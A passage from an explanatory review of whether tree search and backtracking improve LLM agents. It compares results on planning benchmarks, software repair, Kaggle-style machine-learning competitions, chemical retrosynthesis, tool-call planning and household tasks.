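| The final decision and everything about the largest rejected option | 0.0–1.2% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
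| The same, but with paragraphs that simulate only first moves put back | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that simulate only the opponent's reply put back too | 2.1–3.7% |

The reasoning clearly affects the choice, and the model could usually make the same choice again without the deeper paragraphs. Looking deeper may still have helped the first time, because the paragraphs the researchers put back may already contain its results. For example, the model might work through several replies and then end the branch with a paragraph saying "this move looks strong". That paragraph simulates no replies itself, so the researchers would have put it back.

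### Planning benchmarks in a single pass

The four-in-a-row models were poor at using lookahead, but newer reasoning models write long, correct plans in a single pass. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, later updated with newer models) compares LLMs with classical planners, which are search programs that work from exact rules for every action. The researchers created 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Each LLM had one attempt per task and no tools, while each planner had 30 minutes. A program checked every LLM plan, and valid plans of any length counted.

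The tasks are much harder than those in PlanBench, a common benchmark for LLM planning. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks involve at most five blocks and 16 steps, while the new tasks have up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. Scorpion Maidu was the best of the classical planners.

| Domain | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
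| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 21 | 34 | 29 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 38 | 44 | 23 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 10 | 25 | 21 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 35 | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 14 | 16 | 31 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 15 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 27 | 30 | 33 |
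| Total | 205 | 245 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, solved 20 tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

Part of the success comes from avoiding search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, a method that works for any number of blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also found that Gemini 3.0 Pro reduced such puzzles to a series of simple lookups, and that its plans were close to the shortest possible. No similar method works for four-in-a-row, because a good move depends on what the opponent can do next.

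When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the tasks with random letters, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

Outside search can help even the best of these models. The classical planner did better in four domains, including Sokoban, where the player can't pull a box back out of a corner. Running both and keeping any valid plan would solve at least 279 of the 360 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone. The planner would add little computation, since it runs on one processor core and typically finishes within seconds. An agent could therefore try it first wherever the exact rules are available.

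Writing out those rules is often the difficult part. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had LLMs translate task descriptions from ordinary language into formal rules and pass them to a classical planner. The LLM could revise its translation up to four times. The researchers compared this with asking the same model for the plan directly. The PlanBench row averages four sets of tasks.

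| Tasks | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlanBench | 27.8% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Scheduling on a calendar | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Planning meetings | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Planning a trip | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

On PlanBench, the planner added 70 points to GPT-5.4's score and nothing to the other model's. But GPT-5.4's score without the planner is suspiciously low. The smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same tasks, so GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no reasoning. The scores also depend on an LLM grader, and regrading the same GPT-5.4 answers changed the score on a single set by up to 12 points.

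The trip-planning scores probably reflect different ways of counting travel days. The benchmark counts a travel day in both cities, while the GPT models La Malfa and colleagues inspected counted it only in the city of departure. A planner can't correct this, because it solves the problem as the model stated it. On Sokoban levels with very long corridors, adding the planner raised GPT-5's score from 34% to 40% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%.

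Both studies use a classical planner as the outside search. The planner needs a formal rule for every action, and few websites or code repositories come with such rules. Neither study adds an LLM-guided tree search to a 2026 reasoning model, so it is still unknown how much that combination would gain over a single pass.

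## Results on long tasks in software, machine learning and science

In machine-learning engineering, where an agent may spend 24 hours improving a program, researchers have tested recent reasoning models both inside search programs and on their own. The strong models did at least as well on their own. Results in other fields are more mixed, partly because few studies gave the baseline as much computation as the search.

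### Software repair

In software repair, an agent gets a code repository and a description of a bug, and has to change the code to fix the bug. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, has 2,294 such problems from GitHub. Backtracking is easy because most of the state is in files. A version-control system such as Git can restore the tracked files within seconds, and a snapshot of the whole working environment also restores installed packages and local databases. During a search, the agent can try a risky change in one copy of the repository and leave the others intact.

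*SWE-Search* (2024) applied Monte Carlo tree search to this task, with an LLM scoring the agent's steps. After a code search, for example, the LLM was instructed to check whether the search terms were focused, whether the files found were useful, and above all whether the code was related to the problem. Across five models, the method solved 23% more problems than open-source agents without tree search, a relative gain that would raise a success rate of 20% to just under 25%. The method also used more computation than a single attempt, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tree search from that of the extra computation.

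Tests make the scoring partly reliable, because a crash or a failed test is evidence that doesn't depend on scoring by an LLM. But a repository's existing tests mostly cover behaviour that already worked, so a patch can pass all of them without fixing the bug. The agent can write a new test that reproduces the bug, but if it has misinterpreted the bug report, the test will have the same error as the patch.

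Suppose an agent keeps trying until a patch passes, and the tests accept every correct patch but also some wrong ones. The table shows how often the accepted patch is correct.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Tests accept 20% of wrong patches | Tests accept 5% of wrong patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 68% | 90% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% |

More attempts can't raise these figures, because the agent stops at the first patch that passes the tests. A tree search with the same stopping rule has the same limit unless a larger share of its patches are correct. On hard bugs, better tests may therefore help more than extra branches.

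Current coding agents already run tests, read the errors and restore files without a search program. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Sghaier and colleagues of 35 releases of software-engineering *harnesses*, the programs that run a model as an agent. With the model held fixed, the study found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench. It examined harness changes in general rather than tree search, and it doesn't rule out small gains. Controlled comparisons of search methods for coding agents are easier to find in machine-learning engineering.

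### Searching over versions of a program

MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. An agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one against the human competitors. The agent can measure its progress on validation data, which it holds back from training, but its final score comes from hidden test data.

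Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat this as a tree search in which each state is a complete program and each branch is a revision. A fixed rule chooses what to do next:

1. If there are too few initial programs, *draft* a new one from scratch.
2. If a program has crashed and hasn't used up its repair attempts, *debug* it using the error log.
3. Otherwise, *improve* the best working program by making one change, such as switching the training algorithm, so that the effect of the change is measurable.

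The model receives a summary of earlier attempts and their scores instead of the full history. AIDE can return to any earlier program, but the third rule usually selects the best one so far.

On MLE-bench, OpenAI's researchers compared AIDE with two agents that don't use a tree, MLAB and OpenHands.

| Agent and model | Valid submissions | Medals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLAB, GPT-4o | 44.3% | 0.8% |
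| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 52.0% | 4.4% |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 54.9% | 8.7% |
| AIDE, o1-preview | 82.8% | 16.9% |

With the same model, AIDE won twice as many medals as OpenHands, although the two produced valid submissions about equally often. The agents also had different prompts and tools, so this difference isn't purely an effect of search. Changing AIDE's model from GPT-4o to o1-preview nearly doubled its medals.

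Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, varied an agent's search policy (greedy, Monte Carlo or evolutionary) separately from its *operators*, the procedures with which the model drafts, debugs and improves programs. The best pairing raised the medal rate on a smaller version of MLE-bench from 39.6% to 47.7%, and they concluded that the interplay between the two is critical.

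*ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that their analysis identified the operators, and so the edits the model proposes, as a key bottleneck. The analysis also found that programs with good validation scores sometimes do worse on the test data, which can misdirect the search. This is over-optimisation again, with the validation score as the evaluator.

The choice of model also strongly affects results. In a controlled test in *MARS* (2026), Toledo and colleagues' agent won medals in 20.0% of competitions with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

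### A hill-climber against a tree search

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) isolated the search policy by giving six research agents the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and budget of 100 validation runs. In each of the 18 tasks, the agent has to improve the results of working research code, for example for privacy protection or continual learning. The score is the improvement on test data as a share of the full range of the task's metric. Each agent attempted every task three times.

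| Agent | Search policy | Average improvement | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 | 1.43 million |
| Autoresearch | Keeps an edit only if it helps | 0.192 | 1.74 million |
| AIDE | Improves the best program, debugs failures | 0.178 | 1.74 million |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves a population of programs | 0.151 | 0.93 million |
| AI Scientist v1 | Several independent lines of work | 0.132 | 2.29 million |
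| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 1.08 million |

Autoresearch, which Zou and colleagues call greedy, can go back one step because it undoes every edit that fails to raise the validation score, but it doesn't keep older branches to return to. On average, keeping them made no difference on these tasks. Autoresearch did better than the best tree search on nine, worse on eight and equally well on one.

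Zou and colleagues think the result depends on how often small edits help. The hill-climber makes fast progress when they often do, but it gets stuck when most edits fail, because it rejects any change that isn't an immediate improvement, including changes that would have led to something better.

To test this idea, the researchers built an agent that starts as a hill-climber. If its score stops improving for a set number of steps, it branches out from several of the best programs found so far and works on them in turn. It averaged 0.208, which is 0.015 higher than the best tree search, but results varied a lot between attempts. On one continual-learning task, the tree search's three scores had a standard deviation of 0.339, which alone gives its overall average a standard error of about 0.011. The researchers ran the agents before sorting the tasks by how often edits help, so the explanation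 needs a test on new tasks.

The shared editor makes the comparison fairer, but it also takes away each agent's own editing tools. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore understate what the full systems can do.

### A day of work with and without a search program

Brilliantov and colleagues gave agents 24 hours on one graphics processor for each MLE-bench competition. Their main tests used GLM 5.2, a strong open model, on about 30 competitions.

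The study first compared two ways of using the model. In the chat version, the model wrote a whole program as text, and the harness ran the program and returned any error. In the coding-agent version, the model could read files, run commands and fix its own errors before submitting. Switching from the chat version to the coding agent had the largest effect in the study.

Next, they ran a series of coding-agent sessions and varied which earlier solution each new session built on:

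- *Chain* revises the latest solution.
- *Greedy* revises the one with the best validation score.
- *UCB1* balances good scores against solutions it has rarely revised, much like the UCT formula.
- *Best-of-N* starts from nothing every time.

The methods performed nearly the same. The largest difference was between UCB1 and best-of-N, which samples repeatedly without building on earlier work. The share of human entries beaten was on average 2.7 percentage points higher with UCB1 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6). With equal time and hardware, building on earlier work therefore added somewhere between nothing and a few points.

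The researchers then removed the search program. Their agent, Malena, works in one session for the whole 24 hours, and the harness does nothing except tell it to continue when it stops. Malena won significantly more medals than any of the four policies, though its advantage over one of them could be as small as 0.4 percentage points. It won medals in 62.5% of competitions, while the best of four published harnesses using the same model won them in 47.1%. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, the tree-search harness MLEvolve did better on average than Malena, which suggests that weaker models still benefit from an imposed structure.

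Malena was also better at choosing its final submission. Its submissions scored 1.9 percentile points lower than the best solutions it had found, compared with 6.8 points lower for best-of-N. The researchers think this is because Malena used the same validation procedure throughout, which made its scores comparable. Best-of-N's independent sessions may each split the data differently, so the highest score may come from the easiest split.

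Adding agents also improved the solutions found more than the solutions submitted. On a set of 14 competitions, three Malena sessions sharing one machine found solutions that beat 71.8% of human entries, compared with 69.3% for one session. The submitted solutions improved by only 1.3 points, and the medal rate fell from 55.7% to 52.4%, a difference well within the noise.

The systems in these comparisons had equal time and hardware, but their model costs differed. Malena sends its growing history back to the model at every turn, so its model use cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for AiScientist, a harness that starts shorter sessions. Renting the graphics processor for 24 hours adds $24 to $85 to each run, so AiScientist is 10% to 28% cheaper in total.

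In Malena, the model directs the search itself. In the runs the researchers examined, it built one complete program and spent the rest of the time trying changes to it, reusing saved models and code from earlier versions. It could return to anything it had kept in its files. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model may not need an outside program to decide which version to work on next, but not that trying alternatives is useless.

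Other work reports large gains from elaborate systems. *AIRA_2* (2026) beat 81.5% of human entries after 24 hours on a 30-competition version of MLE-bench, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier system. It changed several things at once and used Gemini 3 models, so the gain can't be attributed to search alone. Another 48 hours raised its result by only 1.6 points.

### Planning chemical syntheses

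Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards, a method called *retrosynthesis*. They look for a reaction that would produce the molecule, then for reactions that would produce each ingredient, until they reach chemicals they can buy. A route works only if it supplies every ingredient of every reaction, and an early choice can lead to an ingredient that nobody can make.

Keeping more than one option for each ingredient makes a route much more likely to work. Suppose a reaction needs three ingredients, and each proposed way of making one has a 50% chance of working. With one proposal per ingredient, the whole route works 12.5% of the time (0.5³). With two independent proposals for each, it works 42% of the time (0.75³).

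Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *RETROAGENT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter LLM to control a tree search for chemical synthesis routes. A separate program stores the tree, marks a molecule as solved once a route to it is complete, and lists the molecules that still need work. A specialised chemistry model proposes reactions. The LLM chooses which molecule to work on next and which reactions to add, and can add several at once. Training used reinforcement learning, with rewards for complete routes and small penalties for long routes and heavy use of the chemistry model.

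The table covers 190 difficult molecules whose known routes average six steps. PDVN is a classical search with trained value estimates and no LLM. A "call" is one request to the chemistry model.

| Method | Solved on first attempt | Solved within 50 calls | Solved within 500 calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDVN | 42.6% | 64.7% | 92.1% |
| RetroAgent | 53.3% | 58.4% | 85.1% |
| RetroAgent, one reaction at a time | 40.6% | 52.2% | 79.1% |
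| RetroAgent, no training | 4.4% | 15.9% | 16.6% |

The untrained model had the same tools and stored tree, but its routes rarely exceeded 15 steps, its trees rarely exceeded 75 molecules, and it solved almost nothing new after 100 calls. Storing the search tree therefore doesn't help a model that can't decide how to use it.

Adding several reactions at once raised first-attempt success by 12.6 percentage points. The trained agent added one or two reactions in about 84% of cases and 1.7 on average, so most of the benefit came from keeping one alternative reaction at the right moment. By 500 calls, the advantage had shrunk to six points because both versions had repeatedly attempted the molecules they had missed.

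Some aspects of the comparison with PDVN favour RetroAgent and others favour PDVN. PDVN runs one continuous search and can add up to 50 reactions after each call, while RetroAgent adds few and starts again when an attempt fails. The call count also leaves out the LLM's own computation. Judging both methods on their first attempt favours RetroAgent, because a classical search gets most of its results by continuing after its first route fails. But on 1,000 drug-like molecules from another database, RetroAgent also led at 500 calls, by 84.4% to 80.6%. RetroAgent may generalise better to molecules unlike those in its training data.

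### Planning sequences of tool calls

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of backtracking with real tools. Its agent used a form of depth-first search, which let it abandon a sequence of calls to online services, return to an earlier point and try something else. The search completed more tasks than a ReAct agent that kept making new attempts until it had used the same budget. Few other comparisons give the baseline an equal budget. An LLM judged the answers, and the agent used a 2023 model that often needed more than one try.

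In *SPIRAL*, Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues (2026) studied what a tree search needs to plan tool calls well. In their version of Monte Carlo tree search, an LLM proposes the next call, predicts what the tool would return, and scores whether the step makes sense. No tool runs during planning. The table compares this method with simpler ones on two sets of tasks, one with everyday services and the other with machine-learning tools from Hugging Face.

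| Method | Llama 3.3 70B, everyday | Llama 3.3 70B, Hugging Face | Llama 4 Maverick, everyday | Llama 4 Maverick, Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One chain of thought | 94.9% | 92.5% | 58.0% | 76.4% |
| Plain tree search, 15 rounds | 87.6% | 89.7% | 79.8% | 73.8% |
| Plain tree search, 50 rounds | 86.3% | 89.4% | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| SPIRAL with the same score for every step | 88.3% | 89.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
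| SPIRAL without predicted results | 92.9% | 69.5% | 81.0% | 55.3% |
| SPIRAL | 98.4% | 97.4% | 83.3% | 93.0% |

Plain search did not improve with more than three times as many rounds, and it did worse than a single chain of thought in three of the four columns. Without its scores, SPIRAL performed about as well as plain search. On these tasks, exploring branches helped little unless the search had useful information about them.

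Zhang and colleagues report that SPIRAL used fewer tokens than a vote among three or five chains of thought but made more model calls and took longer. On the everyday tasks with Llama 4, a vote among five chains reached only 60.0%, so extra samples alone don't explain SPIRAL's gain there.

### Splitting a household task into subgoals

An agent in an unfamiliar house can't plan everything in advance because it doesn't know where things are. *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) handles this by splitting the task into subgoals. An agent asked to bring a pudding and a juice to the coffee table might create one subgoal for each item, then split "find the pudding" into "look in the kitchen" and "look in the living room". A separate LLM agent works on each subgoal and sees only that subgoal's history.

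The subgoals form a tree, but the program doesn't score alternatives or restore earlier states, so this isn't tree search in the sense used so far. A *sequence* runs subgoals in order and stops if one fails, while a *fallback* runs them in order until one succeeds. For example, if the pudding isn't in the kitchen, the agent walks to the living room, and any changes it has made to the house remain. Choi and colleagues chose this design because real actions, such as slicing an apple, often can't be undone.

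The experiment used 100 tasks in a simulated home with several rooms and allowed up to 200 decisions per task. These results are for Qwen 2.5 72B. All the methods could draw on examples from earlier tasks. "Notes" are a shared record of where the agent has seen each object.

| Method | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| One complete plan written in advance | 0% |
| 50 plans merged into a tree of actions | 9% |
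| ReAct | 26% |
| ReAct with notes | 31% |
| ReAcTree | 48% |
| ReAcTree with notes | 61% |

Single-pass planning failed completely, and writing 50 plans barely helped, because no plan could include the location of an object the agent hadn't found yet. ReAct could respond to what it saw, but it often kept looking in the same place. In one task it never left the kitchen, although the wine was in the bedroom.

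Two further tests help explain ReAcTree's lead. Without notes or a library of examples, ReAcTree completed 31% of tasks and ReAct 13%, so splitting tasks into subgoals helps on its own. When ReAcTree could only arrange subgoals in sequence, its success rate fell from 61% to 46%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from having a second option when the first failed, which replanning can also provide.

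On 19 tasks that every compared configuration solved, ReAcTree with Llama 3.1 70B took 199 seconds on average and ReAct took 109. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to ReAcTree making more decisions, 75 instead of 60. But each decision also took longer, 2.6 seconds instead of 1.8, perhaps because every new subgoal starts a new prompt and the server can reuse less of its earlier work.

### Searching inside each subgoal

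*Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally* (Kumar, Khatri and Karande, 2026) adds Monte Carlo tree search to ReAcTree. The agent still splits the task into subgoals, but before acting, it simulates different actions within the current subgoal. In theory, this makes the search much smaller. With five options per step, a 12-step task has about 244 million possible sequences, while four subgoals of three steps have 125 each, or 500 in total. The reduction depends on a good split, since the best action for one subgoal may make the next one harder.

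They used Llama 3.1 8B on 100 tasks from ALFWorld.

| Method | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| ReAct | 19% |
| ReAcTree | 24% |
| Tree search over the whole task | 28% |
| ReAcTree with tree search in each subgoal | 65% |

Neither method helped much alone, but together they more than tripled ReAct's success rate. This is the strongest result for combining the two, but Kumar and colleagues don't report a ReAct agent with the same amount of computation. Before each real action, the search could run three simulations of up to ten steps each, for a total of up to 30 simulated actions. It also scored its simulations with rewards from the environment, information the greedy agents didn't have.

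The tasks took only 4 to 12 steps, and Chen and Chen's script had already shown that ALFWorld doesn't require search. The result is therefore better evidence about how to help a small, untrained model than about what long tasks require.

### Learning facts before looking ahead

In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026), the agent plays a game several times and learns from its failures. After each game, an LLM writes short facts that would have helped, such as the position of a hidden hole. The program keeps a fact only if it makes the LLM's predictions about that game more accurate. Before each move in the next game, the LLM uses these facts to propose actions, predict their results and estimate the value of the resulting states.

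The researchers also tested a ReAct agent that had the facts but didn't look ahead. The table shows the total reward over 300 steps in a grid with hidden holes, a small crafting game and three ALFWorld environments.

| Environment | ReAct | ReAct with facts | Facts and lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with holes | −265.2 | 20.2 | 31.8 |
| Crafting game | 92.0 | 149.7 | 150.3 |
| ALFWorld A | 12.6 | 4.7 | 21.3 |
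| ALFWorld B | 12.8 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ALFWorld C | 12.5 | 10.6 | 19.5 |

In the first two environments, the facts alone produced at least 96% of the gain. An agent that has recorded where the holes are can avoid them without simulating a fall. In ALFWorld, the facts alone sometimes made the agent perform worse, and the agent did best when it also looked ahead. Lookahead's small lead on the grid could be due to chance, because the margins of error are wide (for example, ±20.4 on the score of 31.8).

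Looking ahead could even do harm when the agent lacked facts about its environment. On the grid task, *Tree of Thoughts* scored −56.2, which was better than ReAct, but the agent still fell into holes that its simulations had left out.

All the agents had 300 steps in the environment, but the number of model calls differed. With four actions per state and a depth of three, tree search can take 169 calls per decision: 21 to propose actions, 84 to predict their results and 64 to estimate values. ReAct needs one call per decision. Caching and games that end early reduce the number of calls that tree search makes.

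### Which gains come from backtracking

The table separates the main comparisons by what changed between the two versions and whether they had the same budget.

| Task | What changed | Result | Equal budget? | Most likely source of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software repair, 2024 | Added tree search | 23% relative gain | No | Search and extra computation together |
| Kaggle competitions | Restarting → building on earlier solutions | +2.7 percentile points, not significant | Time and hardware | Little or no gain |
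| Research code | Undoing the last edit → tree search | 0.192 → 0.193 | Validation runs | No gain |
| Chemical synthesis, first attempt | One reaction at a time → several | 40.6% → 53.3% | No | Keeping alternatives open |
| Chemical synthesis, 500 calls | One reaction at a time → several | 79.1% → 85.1% | Chemistry-model calls | Keeping alternatives open |
| Online tools, 2023 | Repeated attempts → depth-first search | More tasks completed | Total cost | Backtracking to partial work |
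| Tool plans, Llama 3.3, everyday | Added predicted results and scores | 86.3% → 98.4% | Search rounds only | Better feedback |
| Household tasks | ReAct → subgoals, both with notes | 31% → 61% | Limit of 200 decisions | Decomposition and fallbacks |
| ALFWorld, 8B model | Added search inside subgoals | 24% → 65% | No | Search, environment rewards and extra computation |
| Grid with holes | Added facts, then lookahead | −265 → 20 → 32 | Environment steps only | Facts |

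The *ToolLLM* experiment is the best evidence for backtracking itself, because the baseline had an equal budget for new attempts. The chemistry results also support backtracking, since the trained agent did better when it had a second reaction to fall back on. In both cases, partial work was worth saving and the first choice was often wrong.

The larger gains came mostly from changes other than search. Decomposition and fallbacks nearly doubled success in the household tasks without restoring any earlier state, and a list of known holes helped the grid agent more than looking three moves ahead. In machine-learning engineering, where going back is easy and scores are available after every run, a search program added little once the model could run its own code. The agent could already undo a bad edit and use the validation score to decide when to do so.
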